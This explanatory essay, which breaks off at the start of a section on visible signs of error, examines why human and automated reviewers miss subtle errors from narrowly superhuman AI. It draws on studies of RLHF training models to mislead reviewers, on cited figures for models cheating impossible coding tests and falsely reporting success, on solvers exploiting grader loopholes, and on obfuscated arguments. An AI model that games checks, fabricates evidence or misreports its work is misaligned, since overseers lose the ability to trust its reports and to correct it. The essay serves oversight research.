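# Convincing but subtly wrong answers from narrowly superhuman AI systems, and how to detect them

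## What counts as a subtle error from a narrowly superhuman system

A narrowly superhuman AI system does a particular task better than the people who oversee it, but isn't better at most tasks. It still makes mistakes, even at that task, and its overseers are poorly placed to notice them. A subtle error is a mistake that makes an answer wrong but that a competent overseer is likely to miss in the time available. The overseer may be a person or another program, and may judge answers either to use them or to train the system on those judgments.

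A few lines of Python can contain a subtle error. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) examines a function that ChatGPT wrote for HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 small programming problems. The function should return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's version sorts the common elements but then, in its last line, converts the sorted list to a set, a Python type that does not preserve order. It still passes the tests that come with the problem. In standard Python, whole numbers below eight come out of a small set in ascending order, so two lists that share 2, 3 and 4 give the right result by luck. When both lists are [6, 8, 1], the 8 comes out first and the answer is wrong.

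A reviewer who tried three or four short lists would probably approve that function. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the same mistake on harder problems. Experienced Python programmers had ten minutes to judge a model's solution and could write and run their own tests. One program passed all four of a reviewer's tests, and the reviewer rated it certainly correct. It passed only 26.8% of the full test suite, which people had written without a time limit.

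### Better than whom

The phrase "narrowly superhuman" comes from Ajeya Cotra, who used it in 2021, while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, for models that already beat humans at a particular task or have the potential to. A model only had to be better than some large and relevant group of people, such as the crowdworkers who rate its answers. Her main example was health advice. OpenAI's GPT-3, released the year before, had been trained on a great deal of text about symptoms and remedies. If someone could get it to use that information, it could plausibly advise a sick person better than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would, though a good doctor could still have corrected it.

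"Superhuman" also has a stronger meaning, better than every human, which fits the best chess and Go programs, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. Cotra thought that top Go players probably could not reliably recognise AlphaGo Zero's moves as good. How researchers can count a model's errors depends on which meaning applies. If the model outperforms only its overseers, researchers can bring in better-qualified people to find what the overseers missed, which is known as sandwiching. If it outperforms everyone, researchers have to check its answers another way, such as by a computation, a formal proof or an outcome that people can observe later.

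Health advice has since moved closer to the stronger meaning. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4, running in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, while physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. OpenAI built the benchmark itself, and a high score may not carry over to clinical practice.

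Go is harder for people to judge than health advice, but it is easier to train a model on, because a program can work out from the rules whether a game was won or lost. That signal keeps working however strong the player becomes, and nobody has to understand the moves, though a Go program trained this way can still make mistakes. Nobody can write a formula that scores an answer about chest pain, so the natural substitute is to have people rate the answers. Their ratings become least reliable where the model surpasses them.

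*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) puts tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks have clear criteria and answers that experts reliably agree on, while fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about them. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. They easily recognise a picture of a bus, for example, even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes it one. Overseers are more likely to go wrong on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of an AI system. They can also misjudge crisp tasks. Whether a program is correct has a definite answer, but a reviewer with ten minutes can still get it wrong.

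### Correctness, approval and reward

Overseers' verdicts have the most effect when developers train models on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers and train a reward model to predict those judgements. They then adjust the original model, over many rounds, to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

Wen and colleagues keep three quantities apart here:

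- True correctness is what the developers actually want. In the programming experiment, a solution counted as correct if it passed every test in the full suite, about 34 per problem.
- Human approval is the verdict of a person with limited time and ordinary weaknesses, in this case a programmer with ten minutes.
- The automatic reward imitates human approval, because asking a person about every answer during training would cost too much.

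They had too few human ratings of code to train a reward model, so they built the automatic reward by hand. In a pilot study, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the suite. This reward correlated with reviewers' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as one reviewer's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). True correctness correlated with reviewers' verdicts at only 0.49. Training on this reward therefore pushes a model towards code that a hurried reviewer would pass, some of which is incorrect.

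When a model exploits the gap between the automatic reward and human approval, people can often see the problem. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising model that raised its score on an automatic metric by producing barely readable summaries, which a reader will reject. The gap between human approval and correctness is more dangerous, because the person who would have to notice the error has already misjudged the answer.

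Automatic graders also disagree with each other. On HealthBench, an earlier OpenAI test of health answers, one language model grades another's answers against a list of criteria. In *MeditronFO* (2026), replacing the original grader, GPT-4.1, with Gemma-4-31B raised one model's score by 6.9 points on the full test and by 11.6 on its hard subset, but lowered it by 6.4 on the part that uses consensus criteria, so no single correction could convert one grader's scores into the other's. A developer who used either grader as a training reward would be training toward one particular approximation of what physicians think.

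### Neighbouring kinds of failure

An obvious mistake is one the overseer's ordinary check would catch, such as a program that crashes on its first test or an argument that defends one answer and concludes with another. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that weaker models make more of these surface errors. In the wrong solutions of stronger models, an early slip, such as a missed case, tends to carry through reasoning that is otherwise consistent. Whether an error is subtle also depends on the check, since a bug that escapes a ten-minute review may be obvious to someone with a day and a larger set of tests.

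Bowkis and colleagues reserve the word "scheming" for a system that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, and they argue that research produced by AI could contain serious undetected errors without any scheming. Wen and colleagues similarly distinguish models that researchers have built to mislead, for instance by prompting them to deceive or training them to write vulnerable code when a trigger appears, from models that come to mislead people as a side effect of ordinary training. A reviewer can seldom tell from one flawed program which process produced it, but the distinction still matters because a method that finds lies may depend on the system representing its answer as false, which a mistaken system need not do.

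Other answers are correct but look wrong, such as AlphaGo Zero's stranger moves, and an overseer who rejects one has raised a false alarm. Ordinary reviewers make this error too. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are short checks on what must be true of a function's output. One example concerns a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The AI's assertion compares each number with the others but skips pairs with equal values, when it should skip only the pairing of a number with itself. It therefore rejects a correct result when a list contains the same number twice.

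The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, with about the same confidence in both. Their false acceptance rate (the share of wrong items that a checker accepts) was therefore about 51%, and their false alarm rate on correct items was about 26%.

To measure false acceptance, researchers must already know which answers are wrong. They can compare natural errors with ground truth, as in that experiment, or insert errors on purpose and count how many a checker finds. Software engineers have long used planted errors to test their tests. As Liu and colleagues explain, engineers take a working program and make many altered copies, each with one small bug, such as a "less than" changed to "less than or equal to". The share of altered copies that a test suite exposes measures the suite's strength. Researchers know where a planted error is, but the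 errors a system makes by itself may not be as easy to find. Ground truth can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues found 18 faulty reference solutions in HumanEval, and a faulty reference can make a correct answer look wrong.

### The arithmetic of review

How much an overseer's weakness matters depends on how often the system errs in the first place. Let *e* be the share of all answers that are wrong, *a* the false acceptance rate, and *f* the false alarm rate. The checker accepts a fraction *ea* of all answers wrongly and a fraction (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) rightly. So the share of accepted answers that is wrong is

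*ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)).

Take two invented systems, each giving 1,000 answers. The stronger one errs less often, but the checker misses more of its errors.

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate *e* | 20% | 5% |
| False acceptance rate *a* | 50% | 70% |
| False alarm rate *f* | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 100 of 200 | 35 of 50 |
| Right answers accepted | 720 of 800 | 855 of 950 |
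| Share of accepted answers that is wrong | about 12% | about 4% |

A user who relies on accepted answers is better off with the stronger system. But the review is less useful for that system, because it catches less than a third of its errors, compared with half of the weaker system's.

Review multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by *a* / (1 − *f*), which is 0.56 for the weaker system and 0.78 for the stronger. At a factor of 1, the checker accepts wrong answers at the same rate as right ones, so its approval carries no information. The programmers Kaufman and colleagues tested had a factor of about 0.69, enough to reduce a 20% error rate to roughly 15%.

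Measured false acceptance rates can be much worse than the invented ones. Zhou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B check solutions to mathematics problems. It rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B, so false acceptance rose from 32% to 83%. If the false alarm rate stayed the same, a system replacing one with a 20% error rate would need an error rate below about 9% for its accepted answers to be any safer.

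In at least one setting, answers that pass a check seem more reliable when they come from a stronger model. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) collected programs that passed the limited tests of two coding benchmarks and ran them on far more thorough ones. Across several model families, the passing programs of weaker models were wrong more often. A weak model could not make up the difference by retrying until a program passed, because extra attempts at a problem do not change the proportion of passing answers that are correct.

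These two results look contradictory partly because terminology varies between papers. Wen and colleagues use "false positive rate" for *a*, the share of wrong answers accepted. Stroebl and colleagues use the same phrase when measuring the share of a model's passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on *e*. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) uses "type-I error" for false acceptance and "type-II error" for false alarms. A stronger model can make errors that are harder to catch and still have fewer errors among its accepted answers.

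Whether a 4% error rate among accepted answers is tolerable depends on how much harm an error does. In the invented example, the stronger system gives about 24 right answers for every accepted wrong one, and the weaker system about seven. If one wrong answer does more harm than 24 right ones do good, as a security flaw might, even the stronger system's accepted answers do more harm than good without a better check.

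When the checker's verdicts are used in training, they shape the next version of the system. Suppose each accepted answer gets a reward of 1 and each rejected answer gets 0. Right answers average 0.9 for both systems, while wrong answers average 0.5 for the weaker system and 0.7 for the stronger one, so the advantage of being right falls from 0.4 to 0.2. For the stronger system, cutting the error rate from 5% to 4% would raise the average reward by 0.002. Keeping the error rate at 5% but making wrong answers more convincing, so that the checker accepts 80% of them instead of 70%, would raise it by 0.005.

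## Theoretical reasons why such errors escape human review

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute gave five reasons why errors in AI-generated research may be harder to find than errors in human research. One, which they call optimisation pressure, is that training on reviewers' verdicts can reward more convincing errors. The others are that AI systems can make mistakes unlike those people make, give arguments that people cannot follow, repeat the same errors across outputs, and produce a large volume of work.

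They were writing about a plan in which AI agents gradually take over AI safety research, and the results feed into an estimate of whether the next system is safe to deploy. Most of the argument applies equally to code, proofs or medical advice. Only one of the five problems, arguments that people cannot follow, requires a system more capable than its reviewers, though greater ability may make the other four worse.

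The argument that such errors escape human review is mostly a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from April 2026 for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But they accept that people can still catch many current errors fairly easily.

### How training selects for hidden errors

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. Eighty of the errors are obvious, and a reviewer catches 90% of those. The other 20 are hidden, and the reviewer catches 10%. Developers then train the model on the reviewer's verdicts. Training removes 90% of the obvious errors because the reviewer rejects most of them, but it removes only 10% of the hidden ones because the verdicts give the model little information about them.

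| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous errors | 80 | 8 |
| Hidden errors | 20 | 18 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 74 of 100 | 9 of 26 |
| Share caught | 74% | 35% |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 26 | 17 |

The reviewer is as careful as before, but most of the easily caught errors are gone. Users are better off, because 17 errors now reach them instead of 26. But people may misjudge how many errors remain. A manager who still believes that review catches 74% of errors would see nine caught, infer that the model made about 12, and expect about three to have reached users.

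The number of missed errors can rise only if training creates hidden errors. With *C* conspicuous errors and *H* hidden ones, the reviewer misses 0.1*C* + 0.9*H*. If *C* falls to 8, that total exceeds the original 26 only when *H* is above 28. This would happen if more than 10 of the 72 conspicuous errors that training removed turned into hidden ones, for example because the model learned to fix whatever reviewers noticed without getting the answer right. Wen and colleagues' RLHF experiments, covered in the next section, tested for such a shift.

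The total can also rise even if the model doesn't change. More errors may get past people than before if they ask for more than about 1,530 answers instead of the 1,000 they used to ask for, or if they give the model harder questions because it seems reliable. If they stop reviewing altogether, all 26 remaining errors get through, as many as the reviewer missed before training.

Even without training, a developer can select answers by generating many and keeping the one that a checker scores highest. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives the expected quality of the chosen answer as ρ × *M*, where ρ is the correlation between the checker's score and true quality, and *M* is the expected score of the best of *N* answers. Quality and scores are both measured in standard deviations above the average. If ρ is 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, the top-scoring answer out of 16 scores about 1.8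 on average and has a true quality of about 0.9. Out of 4,096 answers, the figures are about 3.6 and 1.8. Going from 16 to 4,096 answers therefore improves the chosen answer, but it also doubles the gap between its score and its true quality.

The formula assumes that the correlation stays the same as selection gets stronger. But the paper cites work by Gao and colleagues in which optimising against a fixed reward model kept raising its scores while true quality peaked and then fell.

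Repeated feedback can have a similar effect. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a solver model writes a proof, a grader (usually the same model) points out flaws, and the solver revises the proof over many rounds. Some proofs settle into a form that is wrong but accepted by the grader, which treats fatal flaws as minor slips. For 28 of 30 olympiad-style problems, an earlier system of this type produced a proof that its own grader gave full marks in five separate gradings. A grader with a reference solution found most of these proofs completely wrong. Dang and colleagues traced the failure to a logical loophole in the grader's instructions, which the solver exploited without any further training. In their own system, the grader returns only a short list of mistakes, which leaves less for the solver to exploit.

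### Unfamiliar mistakes and unfamiliar arguments

Reviewers tend to look hardest for the mistakes people usually make, but an AI system may make different ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test of whether another model is scheming and names the file scheming_test.py, which could reveal to the other model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might never think to check for it. More subtly, models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from small clues, so the wording of a test could reveal its origin in a way that no reviewer would notice.

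Mistakes like the file name are elementary and easy to fix once someone points them out, and reviewers can learn to look for them. Reviewers probably miss them most often when a system is new, or when an update changes the mistakes it makes.

Pointing out an error may not help when people cannot follow the argument that contains it. A highly capable system might rely on concepts that no person has, or on patterns learned from more data than anyone could read. A strange Go move is a mild example, because the rest of the game gives some evidence of whether the move was good. If the argument is about whether a system is safe to release, people would have to accept or reject it without understanding it, and they might get similar evidence of whether the system is safe only after its release.

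### Correlated outputs and volume

An assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten mislead is about 5%. A reviewer who checks the studies one at a time may find nothing to object to, because the mistake lies in combining them as if they were independent.

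Human researchers can also make the same mistakes as one another, since they share methods and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for AI, because many copies of one model have the same weights and training data, and models trained against the same reward model pick up the same biases. These overlaps can be hard to spot because a group of results can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. When two fair coins are tossed, for example, the first result, the second result and whether they match are three facts. Any two of them are independent, but together they determine the third. A flaw can also spread if agents devise the measure of success that later agents optimise, since an error in that measure affects all of the later work.

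A large volume of results makes it harder both to review each one and to combine them. A reviewer with 40 hours can spend four hours on each of ten reports, but only 24 minutes on each of a hundred. If the error rate stays the same, the hundred reports also contain ten times as many errors. The software researcher Martin Monperrus describes this happening in scientific publishing, where AI can generate a paper in minutes and each submission takes up hours of reviewers' time. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and he recommends automated verification. An automated checker would keep up with the volume, but it may share the blind spots of the system it checks. Reading only the most important reports doesn't solve the problem either if an AI agent chooses them.

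### When later results expose the error

How long an error goes undetected depends on the task. Besides their crisp-to-fuzzy scale, Bowkis and colleagues rate tasks from easy to hard to supervise, based on how reliably people can judge the result. Writing is fuzzy but easy to supervise, so models' success at learning to write well doesn't show that they will learn tasks on which human feedback is unreliable.

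Many tasks that look well defined also require judgement calls. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in another model has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to create, how to interpret the model's actions and what to report. Its code may run without errors even when one of those decisions is wrong.

Repeated testing can correct a bad judgement that everyone shares. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that physics recovers well from such mistakes because its hypotheses are easy to test, and that psychology recovers less well because firm tests are harder. Everyday uses of AI also differ in how easily errors can be found. Users will soon notice a bug that crashes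 a popular program, but they may never notice a poor treatment recommendation, because nobody sees how the patient would have fared on another treatment.

The most important test in safety research is how a system behaves once people rely on it, and a failure there could be catastrophic. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about part of this work, arguing that much of it looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. That seems right for experiments on existing systems, which other researchers can repeat. It is less reassuring about using those experiments to predict how a much more capable system will behave, because nobody can safely test such a prediction by releasing the system.

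### What an evaluator cannot tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a limit on every evaluator, human or machine. Let *P*(*s*) be everything an evaluator takes in when it examines an output *s*. The evaluator applies some rule *g* to *P*(*s*), so its verdict is *g*(*P*(*s*)). If another output *t* looks identical to the evaluator, then *P*(*s*) = *P*(*t*), and both outputs must get the same verdict. A longer rubric can change *g*, but it can separate the two outputs only if it also makes the evaluator look at something new, which changes *P*.

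In Mahran's example, each worked solution has a final answer from 0 to 9 and either valid or flawed reasoning, so there are 20 possible solutions. A judge whose rubric covers only the final answer can distinguish only ten groups, each containing a valid and a flawed solution with the same answer. If the correct answer is 7, the judge must accept both solutions with that answer or reject both, however long the rubric is.

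A second judge who looks only at the reasoning can only tell valid solutions from flawed ones. Together, the two judges can distinguish all 20. A third judge who also looked only at final answers would add nothing. In general, another checker lets the group distinguish more outputs only if it can tell apart at least one pair that all the existing checkers confuse. The theory may also explain why AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, a finding by Goel and colleagues that Mahran cites.

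ChatGPT's faulty list function passed its HumanEval tests because they had a blind spot of this kind. More tests on whole numbers below eight would not have exposed the fault.

An evaluator that cannot tell two outputs apart cannot discover this blind spot by itself. When it sees the outputs separately, it has no reason to suspect that they differ. Its approval looks the same as approval from an evaluator that would have caught an error, so evidence of the blind spot has to come from a different checker or from later events.

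The theorem doesn't predict how often errors escape, and it treats perception as exact, whereas a real reviewer may notice a flaw on one reading and miss it on the next. It also explains less about someone who reads a whole proof carefully. That person can see that the wording of a valid proof differs from that of a flawed one, but may not know that the difference matters. Mahran accepts that distinguishing cases is necessary for competence but not sufficient. The theorem is therefore most useful for analyzing checks that leave information out, such as a small set of tests or a score for the final answer.

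### Is checking easier than producing?

Most people find it easier to check work than to do it, which seems to count against much of this argument. According to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has sometimes summarised his view as "verification is easier than generation". *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the common explanation that producing a good answer involves searching a vast space of possibilities, while evaluating one does not. If that holds widely enough, people could remain good judges of systems somewhat more capable than themselves.

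The objection is strongest when a correct answer comes with a short certificate, meaning evidence that anyone can check quickly. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Formal proofs can be much longer, but a computer checks every step, so people don't need to be able to follow the argument. They still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

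Computer scientists often express the same intuition through the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Roughly, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and the conjecture is that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. But because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, the conjecture gives no reason to think that a safety assessment or a large program is easy to check.

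*Proof-Carrying Cognition* requires a checker to give verdicts that track the truth, take far less work than producing an answer, and stay reliable when a model optimises against it. The paper argues that such checkers exist today only in areas with formal rules, such as proof checking, program execution and games. Even running a program shows only what it does on the inputs someone tries. For tasks without an exact check, *Rubric Curriculum RL* claims only that choosing answers with an approximate judge raises their expected quality, without guaranteeing that any of them is correct.

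Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do and of tasks that are not. A sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it, and checking every claim in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei also suggests that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works. That is true of its visible features, but a layperson could not tell whether the site is secure.

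An overseer can also refuse answers that are too hard to check. For instance, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. The overseer can therefore accept only programs that obviously stop or that come with a proof that they do. This is probably the best defence of the objection, and it works well when easily checked answers are good enough. However, the overseer will also reject some correct answers, perhaps including those where the system's greater ability was most useful.

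Long arguments are harder to review. One bad step is enough to reject a proof, and a reviewer can often quickly confirm a flaw that someone else has pointed out, but to accept the proof the reviewer must be satisfied with every step. Suppose a reviewer wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps. A sound 10-step argument will get through without a false alarm about 90% of the time, but a sound 200-step argument only about 13% of the time. Investigating every doubt makes the review very slow, while dismissing doubts without checking them lets some real errors through. Dang and colleagues add that a grader that cannot solve the problem may be unable to tell a fixable gap from a fatal one. In some flawed arguments, even a critic cannot locate the faulty step, which researchers call the obfuscated-arguments problem.

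A proof checker rejects a step that depends on an unstated assumption, but a reader who takes that assumption for granted will supply it without noticing. Ten reviewers who accept the same theory of how models behave could all approve a study that depends on it.

Omissions are hard to find because there is nothing on the page to question. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that even a perfect judge of individual items cannot certify that a list is complete, unless the judge can check every item left off it or has some independent guarantee, such as knowing how many items there should be. They took 240 answer keys, each listing words that fit a given meaning, and made one version of each with two wrong words added and another with two right words removed. They then asked AI models to correct the keys. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B caught 71% and 86% of the wrong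 words, but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. Both also deleted about two words from each key that was already correct, so part of their success with wrong words came from a general tendency to delete words.

The larger Qwen2.5-72B restored 38% of the missing words, but it also proposed more than five extra words for each correct key. Some of those may have been good answers, because WordNet, the database behind the keys, leaves out some synonyms. A reviewer who knew how many words belonged in a key could have seen that some were missing, but not which ones. The reviewer of a safety assessment doesn't have even a count to check against, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a system could fail.

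## Experiments on people who check AI answers

Wen and colleagues ran the first controlled test of whether training on human approval produces errors that people miss. They showed reviewers answers from the same model before and after RLHF and compared the reviewers' verdicts with ground truth. RLHF barely improved the model's accuracy, but reviewers accepted many more of its wrong answers after RLHF than before. A later re-analysis found serious faults in the training set-up, so the size of the effect is doubtful, especially on reading questions. In most newer experiments, researchers plant errors in AI output, or give doctors advice that the researchers know is wrong, and measure how people respond. These experiments don't test the effects of training.

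### Reviewers before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues took the programming problems described earlier from a benchmark called APPS. They also used reading questions from QuALITY, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words). They cut each reading question to two options, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose an option and argue for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had already settled which option was correct.

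The models were Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming, each with about seven billion parameters. For reading, Wen and colleagues tried two rewards. The task-specific reward imitated people's verdicts on arguments for answers to reading questions. The general reward came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies.

The reading reviewers were 35 native English speakers from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The programming reviewers were 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python well. Wen and colleagues had started with 45 reading reviewers and 20 programming reviewers, but dropped those who agreed blindly with the model, worked carelessly or cheated, for instance by submitting what looked like ChatGPT's verdicts. Each task had 250 questions, and reviewers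 had three minutes to check a reading answer and ten to check a program. Reviewers did not know which version of the model had written an answer, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in share of answers accepted (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Reviewers' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
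| False acceptance rate, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 per task, so the rise cannot be due to the model failing different questions after training. With the general reward, accuracy on reading questions was about 52% before training and 50% after, no better than guessing between two options. Errors were no rarer after training but were harder to see, so the wrong answers that reviewers accepted rose from roughly 22% of all answers to roughly 35%. With the task-specific reward, reviewers misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than chance.

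Error rates rose for most people, not just a few gullible reviewers: 71% of the reading reviewers with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one, and nine of the ten programmers. People also put in no less effort on the trained model's answers. Reading reviewers used their full three minutes on both versions, while programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The statistical evidence for the programming result is weak (p = 0.049) because there were only ten programmers.

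Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the untrained model's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. One question asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals. The trained model wrongly answered that publishers would gain money, and supported this with statistics that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. The reviewer agreed and gave the statistics as a reason. The trained model also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support its wrong answers, so confirming that a quotation was real did not show that the answer was right.

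The trained programming model wrote fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made reviewers rely on tests instead of reading the code. In one pair of wrong programs, the untrained model's version passed 58.1% of the full test suite, while the trained model's passed only 32.6%. The clear layout of the untrained model's program let a reviewer see that it missed a case. The reviewer struggled to follow the trained model's program, wrote three tests, and accepted it as correct when it passed them all. Programmers also tended to look first for code that might crash on unusual inputs, such as a reference to a position beyond the end of a list, and the trained model wrote less code of this kind.

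Wen and colleagues then trained both models on true correctness and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, and false acceptance rose much less than before. This run did not reward the reading model for its arguments, which were generally unconvincing and led reviewers to choose "unsure". Programmers became more confident and better calibrated. The comparison suggests that the choice of reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers so persuasive.

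### Faults in the training set-up

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a re-analysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll for the 2026 ICLR blog track, found major bugs in the original study's code. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. An average QuALITY passage would not have fitted in full anyway, because Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened stories. The reward models were not given the story at all.

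A model in that position can do little except guess and argue well, and its reward can depend only on how plausible its argument sounds. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The reward models are an extreme case of the blind spot that Mahran's theorem describes.

To fix the set-up, Chandna and colleagues then switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, gave the full story to both the model and the general reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

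No people reviewed the answers in the repaired experiment, so nobody measured how convincing the wrong ones were. About 28% of the answers were still wrong, and these errors may have been harder to catch than those before training, even though there were fewer of them. Chandna and colleagues also had enough computing power for only one run at a time, and they did not retest the task-specific reward. They do not dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in deployed products trained on users' reactions.

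Wen and colleagues said they limited the information deliberately, because people who judge AI answers often cannot check long sources either. This argument has some merit, since most people would need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage and the reviewers had three. But a narrowly superhuman system has knowledge that its overseer lacks. In the original experiment, neither the model nor the reward model had the whole story, and in the repaired one both did. Neither experiment covers the most relevant case, where only the model has it.

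The programming result is less affected. About 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input limit of 384 tokens. The output limit, also 384 tokens, may have encouraged dense code, which could explain part of the loss of readability. But if the same limits applied when Wen and colleagues trained on the full test suite, the limits alone cannot explain why false acceptance rose so much more with the two-test reward. The finding is plausible, but it comes from ten students, a small model and a very crude reward. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication with human reviewers and a newer model.

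### Planted errors in AI ratings and drafts

In a July 2026 experiment, Dong, Lin and Lee (*EduPanel*) tested experts on AI errors whose size and position the researchers controlled. They built an AI system that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, pacing and the use of examples. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos on ten such qualities. For each quality, they then saw the AI's rating and reasons, said how much they agreed, and could change their own rating. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong, but not that some of its ratings were deliberately false.

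The 26 valid planted errors were each at least two points away from the AI's real rating. Experts caught 44% of them, putting their agreement at 1 or 2 out of 5, and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four, which is the full width of the scale. By the earlier arithmetic, an expert's acceptance multiplied the odds that a rating was wrong by about 0.62, close to the 0.69 for the programmers Kaufman and Murali tested.

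Experts often noticed an error without acting on it. They changed their own ratings 21% of the time when they saw a planted error, and 17% of the time when they saw a correct rating. Some of this inaction was reasonable, because an expert who had already given a sound rating could reject the AI's and keep their own. Dong and colleagues' figures imply that only about 11 of 312 ratings moved towards a planted error. But the experts seldom changed their ratings in response to the AI's correct ones either. The arrangement protected them from bad advice mainly because they had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's.

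In many real workflows, an AI's draft goes out unless someone changes it. When a doctor uses AI to answer a patient's message, for example, an error that the doctor notices but leaves alone still reaches the patient. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation of this by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-written replies and examined the physicians' edits. Four of the replies contained errors. According to Epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. The edits alone don't show how many of those physicians had noticed the error.

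Some of those errors were omissions, which the previous section suggested would be especially hard to find. But Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements. Doctors may be better at finding omissions than the AI models that tried to repair word lists because doctors know from practice what a reply should contain. A reviewer without that experience might do worse.

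### Visible signs of error

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, reviewers could reject some of the model's wrong arguments before RLHF because the arguments were incoherent. If wrong answers generally looked different from right ones, people could learn the signs without knowing the subject. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) looked for such signs in Apple's on-device language model, a model of about three billion parameters that developers can build into their apps.

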